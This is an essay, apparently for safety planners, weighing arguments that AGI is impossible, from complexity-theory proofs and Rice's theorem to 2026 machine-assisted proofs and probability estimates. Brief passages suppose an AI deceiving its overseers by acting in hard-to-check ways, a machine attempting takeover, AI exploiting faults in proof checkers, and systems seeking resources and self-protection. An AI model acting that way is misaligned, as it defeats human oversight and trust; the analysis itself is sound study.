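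Ingenia also gets error-free data, the use of any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these generous conditions, building human-like AI from real data must be at least as hard.

Their proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A source produces pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is true of the source:

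- Some fast program of length k or less predicts y from x every time.
- No program of length k or less predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the margin in the second case is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so tossing a coin would do as well. The task is to find out which case holds. That looks easy, since the cases could hardly be further apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The proof of the Ingenia theorem then runs as follows:

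1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any source from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it.
3. Run Ingenia's method on pairs from the source and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
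5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Ingenia therefore has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any attempt to reach human-level complexity by learning will consume astronomical resources. They argue that a system developers finish in a realistic time will be "off by light-years", however impressive it looks, and that anyone who finds it very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Building parts such as language and reasoning separately would not help, they argue, because a fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole, which their conclusion rules out.

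### Where the proof loses sight of people

Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the flaw is in step 2, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, published in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to a source that may be nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn from people very well and still be useless on that source, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

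The gap is easy to miss because van Rooij and colleagues use D for human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but for almost any distribution in their proof. Their appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy grants that the proof can work on that reading, but the problem is then how to learn almost any distribution from examples. Real human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, someone predicting a person's chess moves can rule out every illegal move.

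Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 a neural network learned to label them well. If "situation" means a photograph and "human-like behaviour" means the right label, every step of the proof still applies, and it would follow that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. So either the formal problem doesn't match what people mean by the task, or the proof has a flaw, or the network solved an intractable problem.

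A defender could answer that ImageNet's pictures are limited in size, whereas the theorem concerns situations that grow without limit. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this reply. The task is to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a program can learn to do that for pictures of any size. Yet the proof would rule this out too, because no step uses a property of human behaviour that the brightness task lacks.

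The theorem's conclusion is harder to believe because Ingenia has to clear only a low bar, though the low bar was meant to strengthen the theorem. Choosing words is human behaviour, and a phone keyboard that suggests the next word is right far more often than random guessing would be, even with tens of thousands of words to choose from.

A planner can apply the same test to any impossibility proof without following all of the mathematics, by replacing AGI with something that exists and checking whether any step fails. If every step still holds, the proof rules out something that exists, so there is a mistake in the proof or its definitions, even if only an expert can find it. If a step fails, the proof passes the test, but this is much weaker evidence that it is correct, because a bad proof can pass too.

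Van Rooij and colleagues proved a weaker result, that for every fast learning method there is some source it cannot learn, even though a short, fast program fits that source perfectly. To rule out AGI by learning, they would need to prove that no fast method can learn one particular source, human behaviour. Their proof allows a different source for each method, so some fast method might still learn human behaviour. Guerzhoy describes the weaker result as well known since the 1980s. It also relies on an unproved assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that covers programs that make random choices.

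The theorem also doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's job easier in several ways, but they made it harder in another by requiring a method that works for every source.

The argument is stronger against people who call AGI inevitable. Anyone who says that enough data and computing power must produce AGI is assuming that a feasible method exists, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that one does.

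### Inductive bias

Different patterns can fit the same examples equally well but give different answers for other cases. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of those patterns over another, and every method needs one. Suppose situations have three yes-or-no features, giving eight possible situations, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for six. There are four ways to fill in the other two answers. If all four are equally likely, any guess about an unseen situation has a 50% chance of being right, however the learner made it.

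The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this example. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. If this ruled out AGI, it would also rule out spam filters and learning by children. The problems that people and spam filters face are not a random draw from all possible problems. As Guerzhoy notes, how well learning from experience works is a contingent fact about our universe.

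The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suits photographs. It applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so what it learned about ears in one corner also helped it find ears in another. That bias would not have helped if someone had shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

*The subset parity learning problem* examines a task that is infeasible for one learning method and easy for another. The task is like working out which of 100 switches control a lamp, when the lamp is on only if an odd number of those switches are on. The learner sees random settings of all 100 switches and whether the lamp was on each time. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error a little. In this task, the error gives almost no guidance on which adjustments to make, because a guess that is wrong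 about even one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. A fairly simple proof shows that gradient-based learning cannot solve the problem in a feasible time as the number of switches grows. Yet a program that treats each observation as an equation, and solves the equations much as in school algebra, needs little more than 100 observations.

This result specifies a task and a kind of method, as a sound proof about human behaviour would also have to. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes to the opposite extreme in claiming that complexity theory has nothing practical to contribute about the limits of AI. That claim is too strong, because a developer can learn from a theorem not to train a network on a task like the lamp.

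Nobody knows whether people will find a bias good enough for general intelligence. Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one, and objects only to the claim that someone has proved they won't.

### Attempts to save the theorem

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a fast process can sample from, which is the closest the authors have come to an answer. The restriction makes sense, since people produce their behaviour in a reasonable time. But it still allows distributions that are nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a cipher or strings of words that no speaker would say. In public statements in 2026, van Rooij did not soften the conclusion.

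Someone could also argue that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out complicated procedures such as encryption. No feasible method could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for such work. If the training data include the written steps, the task may become much easier. If the data leave out the key, we should expect the method to fail, as another person would. An AGI would need to encrypt a message when given the key and the instructions, which ordinary software already does.

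An earlier paper on psychological explanation by van Rooij, Wright and Wareham suggests a better response. When a theory implies that the mind solves an intractable problem, they recommend revising the theory's account of which problem the mind solves. They reject the popular answer that the mind gets by on rough shortcuts. Children come to behave like the people around them after seeing a limited number of examples. If AI-by-Learning implies that this is intractable, their advice would be to revise AI-by-Learning. The obvious revision is to restrict D to situations and behaviours that actually occur, but the proof no longer works with that restriction.

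Children probably don't learn from nothing, because they are born with much of what they need. A defender could raise this as an objection, but inborn structure is a kind of inductive bias, and the theorem is supposed to hold for every learning method, whatever its bias.

### Whether evolution refutes the claim

Guerzhoy bases a second argument on the fact that inborn structure came from evolution, a physical process that produced organisms that speak. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP, as some computer scientists already do, than to believe that the unlikely event happened.

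This argument has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem. P ≠ NP concerns every case of a problem as the cases grow, whereas evolution dealt with one case and had a whole planet and more than three billion years. A third possibility is that this case was easy enough to solve with those resources. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes something similar in computing, where machine learning and other advances already provide most of the benefits expected from P = NP while encryption remains unbroken. Guerzhoy's dilemma therefore fails as it stands, but the third possibility does not support the claim that AGI is impossible.

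Van Rooij and colleagues could also reply that evolution solved a different problem. It never had to reproduce a given pattern of behaviour, because any organism that survived and bred would do. That is right, and it defends the theorem against Guerzhoy's argument. But the same point applies to AGI developers, who don't have to reproduce a given pattern either and can reward a system for succeeding at tasks by any method.

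The possibility that intelligence arose through an unlikely event deserves more attention than Guerzhoy gives it. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose, however small the odds were. This selection effect makes our existence poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. But it doesn't explain why crows and octopuses, which are only distantly related to us, also solve unfamiliar problems. Their abilities suggest that at least part of the path to human intelligence was not an unlikely accident. Planners still can't infer from any of this how much computing power people would need to repeat what evolution did.

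### Problems with no short description

The same test works on claims of mathematical impossibility made outside academic journals. One series of papers, by an author who posts as ICBTheory, proposes an "Infinite Choice Barrier" made up of limits on computability, information and compression. *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* bases the compression limit on the claim that most real-world problems are "fundamentally incompressible".

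The mathematics behind this is sound. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Most strings are therefore incompressible or nearly so.

Most strings are random noise, which people rarely need to deal with. A holiday photograph is easy to compress because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but no program can compress a picture made of randomly chosen pixels by much. A theorem about all strings therefore does not establish the claim about real-world problems, which needs evidence from the real world.

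If incompressible problems stopped every finite machine from being generally intelligent, they would also stop the brain, which is finite and cannot compress random noise either. The author could reply that human thought goes beyond computation, and *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a post making the same case, cites Penrose and Dreyfus. But the conclusion would then depend on whether Penrose or Dreyfus is right, and the argument about compression would be unnecessary.

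### The same standard for theorems about alignment

People who think AGI is possible and dangerous also use impossibility theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can reliably certify that advanced AI systems are safe. The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

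For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then, if Q ever stops, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program will ever stop, which Turing proved no program can do.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to finite systems, which include all real computers. No algorithm can certify safety across all such systems, so exhaustive checking isn't a general solution. No algorithm can decide in general whether a system that rewrites its own code will still be safe after the next rewrite, either. Appointing one AGI to supervise another doesn't help, because someone would have to verify the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing in any way that matters can have a lasting safety certificate.

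Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide for every program whether it sorts a list correctly, just as none can decide for every program whether it is safe. Programmers still prove that particular sorting programs are correct, because they write those programs with a proof in mind and don't have to judge every program anyone could write. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can check a single fixed, finite system, though the check might take too long to be practical. Developers could also build a system that accepts a change to its code only when a proof of safety comes with it. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a sacrifice of generality, which might be large, depending on the system.

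A planner who sets the Ingenia theorem aside because it concerns the worst case cannot then cite these worst-case results as proof that alignment is hopeless. In both cases the planner has to ask how hard the actual task is, whether that is learning from people or checking one particular machine. A planner who gives up on alignment because of worst-case results should also accept that no machine will learn to be human-like, which would leave much less to align.

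Two theorems about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, can appear to conflict. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that language models cannot learn every computable function and so will inevitably hallucinate. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, with enough good data, hallucinations can become so rare as to be statistically negligible. Both can be true, because errors that are certain to occur can still be rare. Karpowicz adds another impossibility theorem but states the conditions under which it applies, and warns that it does not mean every query must fail. A planner could reasonably ask anyone who claims that alignment is impossible to state the conditions and limits of that claim too.

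Hard cases may still matter more for alignment than for learning. Nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to learn, but a system trying to deceive its overseers would have a reason to act in ways that are hard to check. Whether a given system would or could do this depends on that system and cannot be inferred from Rice's theorem.

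## Comparing the arguments with what machines have done

None of the impossibility arguments amounts to a proof, so a planner also has to look at what machines have done. One machine that does a task refutes the claim that no machine ever will. Failures can't prove the claim, because a later machine might succeed. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and write that their thesis is about every machine while a failed test is about only one.

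"General intelligence" is so broad that no single success could refute the claim that machines will never have it. Planners can usually test such an argument on a narrower task that the author says machines can't do, or that one of its premises rules out. If a machine does the task, the author has to give up the premise or explain why it didn't apply. Lucas named only one task, proving the machine's own Gödel sentence, so planners can't compare his argument with what machines do in practice.

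### What the critics expected machines to fail at

| Critic and date | Statement | What machines did |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | No chess program could play even amateur chess | One program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and another beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Penrose, 1994 | Mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm", and computers lack the understanding that mathematicians rely on | AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026 |
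| Landgrebe and Smith, 2021 | AI models cannot emulate the contexts and "ever-shifting intentions" of dialogue | In a 2025 experiment, judges took one model for the human in 73 per cent of conversations |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 9 October 2026 | Machines will not "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material" | Six weeks later, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis |

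Dreyfus made his remark in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Dreyfus later pointed out that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not said computers would never play well. His stronger claim was that good players notice the promising part of the board at once, without counting out moves, and that programs could not do this. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, compensated by examining about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo later did what Dreyfus had thought programs couldn't, at least in Go, by using a neural network to pick out promising moves before searching further.

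In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also used a chess position in which White's pawns formed an unbroken wall. Black had much stronger pieces but could not get past the wall, so White could draw by moving the king behind it. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall, and lost. Penrose concluded that the machine calculated without understanding. That was a fair criticism of Deep Thought, but no chess position can test his main thesis, because chess has finitely many positions and a large enough computer could work out the best move in all of them.

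Penrose's thesis about mathematics is harder to test because he never named a theorem that machines would fail to prove. Still, anyone who believed it would expect computers to search and check while people kept supplying the ideas for deep proofs.

Landgrebe and Smith's newest prediction is false if taken literally. Almost any long question is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) that nobody has written before, and language models routinely answer such questions. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that departs from the patterns in the training data, but they don't say how large the departure must be, so it is hard to know what would count against the prediction.

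### Conversation

Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test much as Turing had described it. Each judge held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid online volunteers, assigned the machines at random and registered their plans in advance. They told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time with those instructions and 36 per cent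 without them. They took ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that they were paying attention.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes of small talk gives intentions little time to change, and that experienced judges would have asked harder questions. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model could pass as human for a month. But a fraudster often needs only a few messages, so the short test covers some of the conversations that worry safety planners.

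### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives much stronger evidence. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called it an incredible accomplishment. In October the company released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

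Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of primes up to n would then differ from the expected total by roughly √n. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the real count stays about that close to the expected total for every n, however large. Up to one million, for example, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The difference of 130 is well under the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

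Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it proved a related result while trying. Alpöge then worked with Claude for months. He steered the search towards an analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude supplied many of the later ideas, some in areas of number theory that Alpöge did not know well. The proof also covers a broader statement, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

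Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The two main things left to verify were that the code proved the right statement and that it did not exploit a fault in the kernel. The second was a serious concern because AI models had become good at finding such faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers during the year. Breitner also built a new checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

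On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel had accepted every one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after two separate tools had confirmed that its conclusion was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and checkers in several programming languages had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a team at Anthropic, also using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which six kernels accepted.

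Two more results followed within two weeks. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls a longstanding conjecture. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both use every product of entries that takes exactly one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds some and subtracts the others. There is a method for computing the determinant in which the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The new theorem rules out any such method for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which is still unproved.

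On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has notions of length and angle. The counterexample is an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the whole space and the single point zero. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version, confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces rather than an easier kind of space, and ran it through three kernels (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The audit credits the work to an internal Claude model,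 while Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation.

### What the proofs show about Lucas and Penrose

All of these proofs lie inside a formal system, so they do not contradict Gödel's theorems. A program that only listed Lean's theorems would eventually have printed the Riemann hypothesis, though perhaps not in any practical amount of time. Lean's system still cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The proof that Breitner's checker never accepts a false result also assumes set theory, as expected from the second incompleteness theorem. These results therefore do not refute Lucas's strict claim.

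However, the Riemann proof settled one question about consistency. Koellner had used Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an example of a system whose consistency nobody could judge. Because the hypothesis is true, that system is consistent, and people learned this with a machine's help.

The results count more strongly against Penrose's view. Everything Claude does is a computation, and it produced ideas that number theorists had lacked for more than 160 years. A defender could answer that Alpöge supplied the insight and Claude the labour, but that doesn't fit the later stages of the Riemann work, and it fits the invariant subspace problem even less well. A better answer is that Claude learned from text by human mathematicians, so its insight comes from minds that have a non-computable faculty. This can't be ruled out, but human mathematicians also learn from other people's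 work. If a computation can start from existing mathematics and reach theorems this deep, the fact that humans can prove such theorems is no longer much reason to believe that the faculty exists.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks people are reading too much into the result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses how much it owed to a brilliant mathematician, to Lean and to Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable, and their answers are much harder to check. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which did not lead to much outside chess.

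Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, drew nearly the opposite lesson. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Solving a problem named in advance is stronger evidence, because a critic could dismiss earlier successes as problems that happened to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

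The two agree more than they appear to, since both think that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. For safety, the important question is which dangerous tasks can be checked this way. Breaking into a network is one, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Someone could accept every theorem of 2026 and still expect AI to stay weak at tasks that can't be checked this way, such as holding power over a hostile population for ten years.

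### Contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith mainly reply to evidence of progress by arguing that the tests are unsound. Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. The problem description or the marking was faulty in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which included private code to prevent such memorisation, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks were also harder.

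This is good evidence that SWE-bench Verified was a poor measure, but some of its faults made models look worse than they were, because the marking sometimes rejected solutions that worked. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems the model had trouble with, so it does not mean that most of the test was faulty.

Landgrebe and Smith propose testing machines on fresh material that developers keep out of training. An unsolved conjecture is close to ideal for this because it has no known proof that could leak into the training data. The closest thing to a proof that could have leaked is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Torres records that the draft became public only on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

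### From "cannot do" to "does not understand"

Other critics accept that the proof is correct but deny that it is worth much. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp, share and learn from. Proofs have traditionally let people check a claim without trusting anyone, and a formal proof too long to read does not do this. The evidence supports them for now. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of the written version at 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

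*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares AI proofs with software. Nobody can look at the numbers inside a neural network and explain how it beats a grandmaster or tells a cat from a dog, but people still say that the program works. Mathematicians may reasonably want more from a proof than users want from a program. But a machine's abilities matter to safety planners even if nobody can explain them, just as a grandmaster can lose to a program whose moves nobody can explain.

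De Toffoli and Duede are mainly concerned with what people understand, while Penrose and Searle are concerned with what the machine understands. In both cases, the claim is no longer that machines cannot do something. If a critic grants that a machine can do a task and says only that it does so without understanding, the argument, like Searle's, does not rule out anything the machine might do.

The exception is when a lack of understanding causes mistakes. Someone who understands arithmetic can answer a question however it is worded, so a critic can predict that a machine without understanding will make mistakes when the wording changes. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect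 the total, which is 190. In 2025 all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on questions with such distractions. Such a prediction is relevant to safety, provided the critic makes it before seeing the results and the same weakness would hinder a dangerous plan.

### What machines still do badly

Current AI systems are surprisingly uneven. According to The Yale Review, a system that outdoes people on advanced mathematics may still fail a primary-school problem, and one that summarises real books accurately may summarise a non-existent book just as confidently. People who are good at one task are often good at similar tasks, but the same isn't true of AI systems. Systems can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. A neural network described in 2018 distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones with high accuracy, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant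 if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared in pictures of malignant lesions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental.

These errors are evidence against the claim that machines already match people at everything, but they give less support to the impossibility arguments. None of Gödel's theorems, non-ergodicity or the Ingenia theorem implies that a machine will fail a school problem and then prove a conjecture in number theory. If Sutskever is right, the weakness comes from how developers train today's models, and other methods might avoid it.

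Unreliability can also make a machine either less or more dangerous. A plan with 50 steps, each of which works 98 per cent of the time, succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time if one failure ruins it. That would hamper a machine trying to take over, though much less if it could notice a failed step and try again. But an unreliable machine in charge of a power station is dangerous even if it has no plan.

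### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some researchers think the debate about impossibility is over because AGI exists. In a commentary in *Nature* early in 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case, people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining one another's brains, and language models now do well on evidence of that kind. Chen and colleagues add that general intelligence has no sharp threshold and does not require a body or independent goals.

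Philosophers who commented on the article were mostly unpersuaded. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any text-based test without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks people can do, but then call it bias to count physical tasks.

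Maudlin's objection is irrelevant if AGI means a machine that can do certain tasks, because a lookup table that could do them all would qualify and would be just as dangerous. Story's point is more useful to a planner, because whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on which tasks are listed. If AGI must match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, even occasional failures at school problems suggest that it has not arrived. If "almost all" tasks are enough, as Chen and colleagues' definition allows, it may have arrived, in which case every argument that such a machine is impossible has already failed. Today's systems are equally dangerous under either definition, so a planner learns more from tracking particular abilities than from waiting for agreement on a definition.

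### The longer record of AI predictions

Optimists have made bad predictions too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, Dreyfus's 1965 report, Searle's Chinese Room, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts, and Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. It concludes that experts were generally overconfident and had a poor record of predicting when AI would arrive. The Dartmouth organisers, for instance, expected ten people to make significant progress on language and abstract concepts in one summer.

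Dreyfus correctly predicted that the rule-based methods of the 1960s would run into trouble, at a time when the people using them promised quick success. His case was strongest where he explained why a particular method would fail at a particular kind of task. Five famous predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate, and predictions often become famous because they were strikingly right or wrong. Still, they are some reason to give more credit to a sceptic who criticises a method in detail than to one who rules out every future method.

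Forecasts have also been both too early and too late. Simon expected a computer to become chess champion thirty years before one did. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

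## Putting a probability on AGI being impossible

A planner who has judged each argument separately still needs a single credence, or subjective probability, that AGI is impossible in principle before setting a budget. Doubts about current methods or dates don't count towards it. There are no past cases to calculate it from, but the planner can split it into smaller judgements that colleagues can dispute one by one. The credences in the worked example are illustrative, and planners should substitute their own.

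### Multiplying the premises

An argument establishes its conclusion only if all its premises are true, so the first step is to multiply the credences in them. Penrose's case against computers needs roughly three premises before it counts against every machine:

1. Some physical process has results that no computer can calculate (credence 0.2).
2. If so, the brain uses that process for abilities an AGI would need (0.2).
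3. If both of those are true, people can never build a device that uses the same process (0.3).

The product is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent. Penrose doesn't defend the third premise, but without it the argument rules out AGI only on ordinary computers.

A planner who forgot the words "if so" might estimate how likely it is that the brain uses an uncomputable process at all. On these figures, that probability is 4 per cent, which already includes the doubt about the first premise. Multiplying by 0.2 again would count that doubt twice and give the whole argument a probability of 0.24 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent.

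Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, warn against this mistake and against overlooking other routes to the same outcome. Their own forecast multiplies ten probabilities, and they admit that any such method "is almost fated to produce low odds". Ten premises with a credence of 0.8 each have a joint probability of only 11 per cent, so anyone can make an argument look weak by splitting it into enough premises. It is fairer to assign probabilities only to the few premises that people really dispute and treat the rest as certain.

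The step from the premises to the conclusion may need its own probability. For instance, Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that the human environment is non-ergodic, but it is much less likely that this makes machine general intelligence impossible.

### Combining the arguments

The planner next works out the chance that at least one of the arguments is sound. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems is his reason for thinking quantum collapse is uncomputable, so the planner can reasonably count the arguments from Gödel and from physics as one. Adding the arguments from complexity, tacit knowledge and the intractability of learning makes four.

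Suppose each of four arguments that AGI is impossible has a 1.2 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is at most the sum, 4.8 per cent. If the arguments are independent, it is 1 − 0.988⁴, or about 4.7 per cent. It is lower if they share premises, because they then tend to fail together. If all four are the same argument in different words, it is only 1.2 per cent.

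The number of papers arguing that AGI is impossible is a poor guide to the probability that it is. Ten papers that all depend on Penrose's claim about mathematicians raise that probability barely more than one does. Adding up the probabilities that each argument is sound still gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one is, however much the arguments overlap. If a plan is acceptable at that limit, the planner doesn't need to work out the overlap.

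### A reserve for arguments nobody has thought of

AGI could also be impossible for a reason that nobody has proposed. People have been proposing new arguments since 1961, and someone may yet find a better one. Allowing 2 per cent for unknown arguments raises the ceiling to 6.8 per cent.

Nobody can measure how much probability to reserve for undiscovered arguments, but the reserve has some limits. Such an argument would have to explain why a brain can do something that no machine could, and it would have to be consistent with everything machines already do. The reserve also shouldn't grow each time a known argument fails. If a planner moved the lost credence into the reserve after every rebuttal, no rebuttal could reduce the total probability that AGI is impossible.

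### Updating on the evidence

The last step uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The new odds that the argument is right equal the old odds times the chance of the result if the argument is right, divided by the chance of the result if the argument is wrong.

Suppose a planner gives an argument a credence of 5 per cent, which is odds of 1:19. Suppose also that a certain result has a 5 per cent chance of happening if the argument is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. If the result happens, the odds fall by a factor of ten to 1:190, and the credence falls to about 0.5 per cent.

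If a result was equally likely whether or not the argument is right, credence in the argument stays the same. Lucas's argument did not make any of the mathematical proofs of 2026 less likely, so those proofs don't change its credence. An argument that yields no predictions can keep its credence this way, but it usually has little coverage too, so it hardly affects a safety budget.

In the worked example, suppose the proofs count ten to one against Penrose's argument and have no bearing on the other three. The probability assigned to his argument falls from 1.2 to about 0.12 per cent, but the ceiling on the total falls only from 6.8 to about 5.7 per cent.

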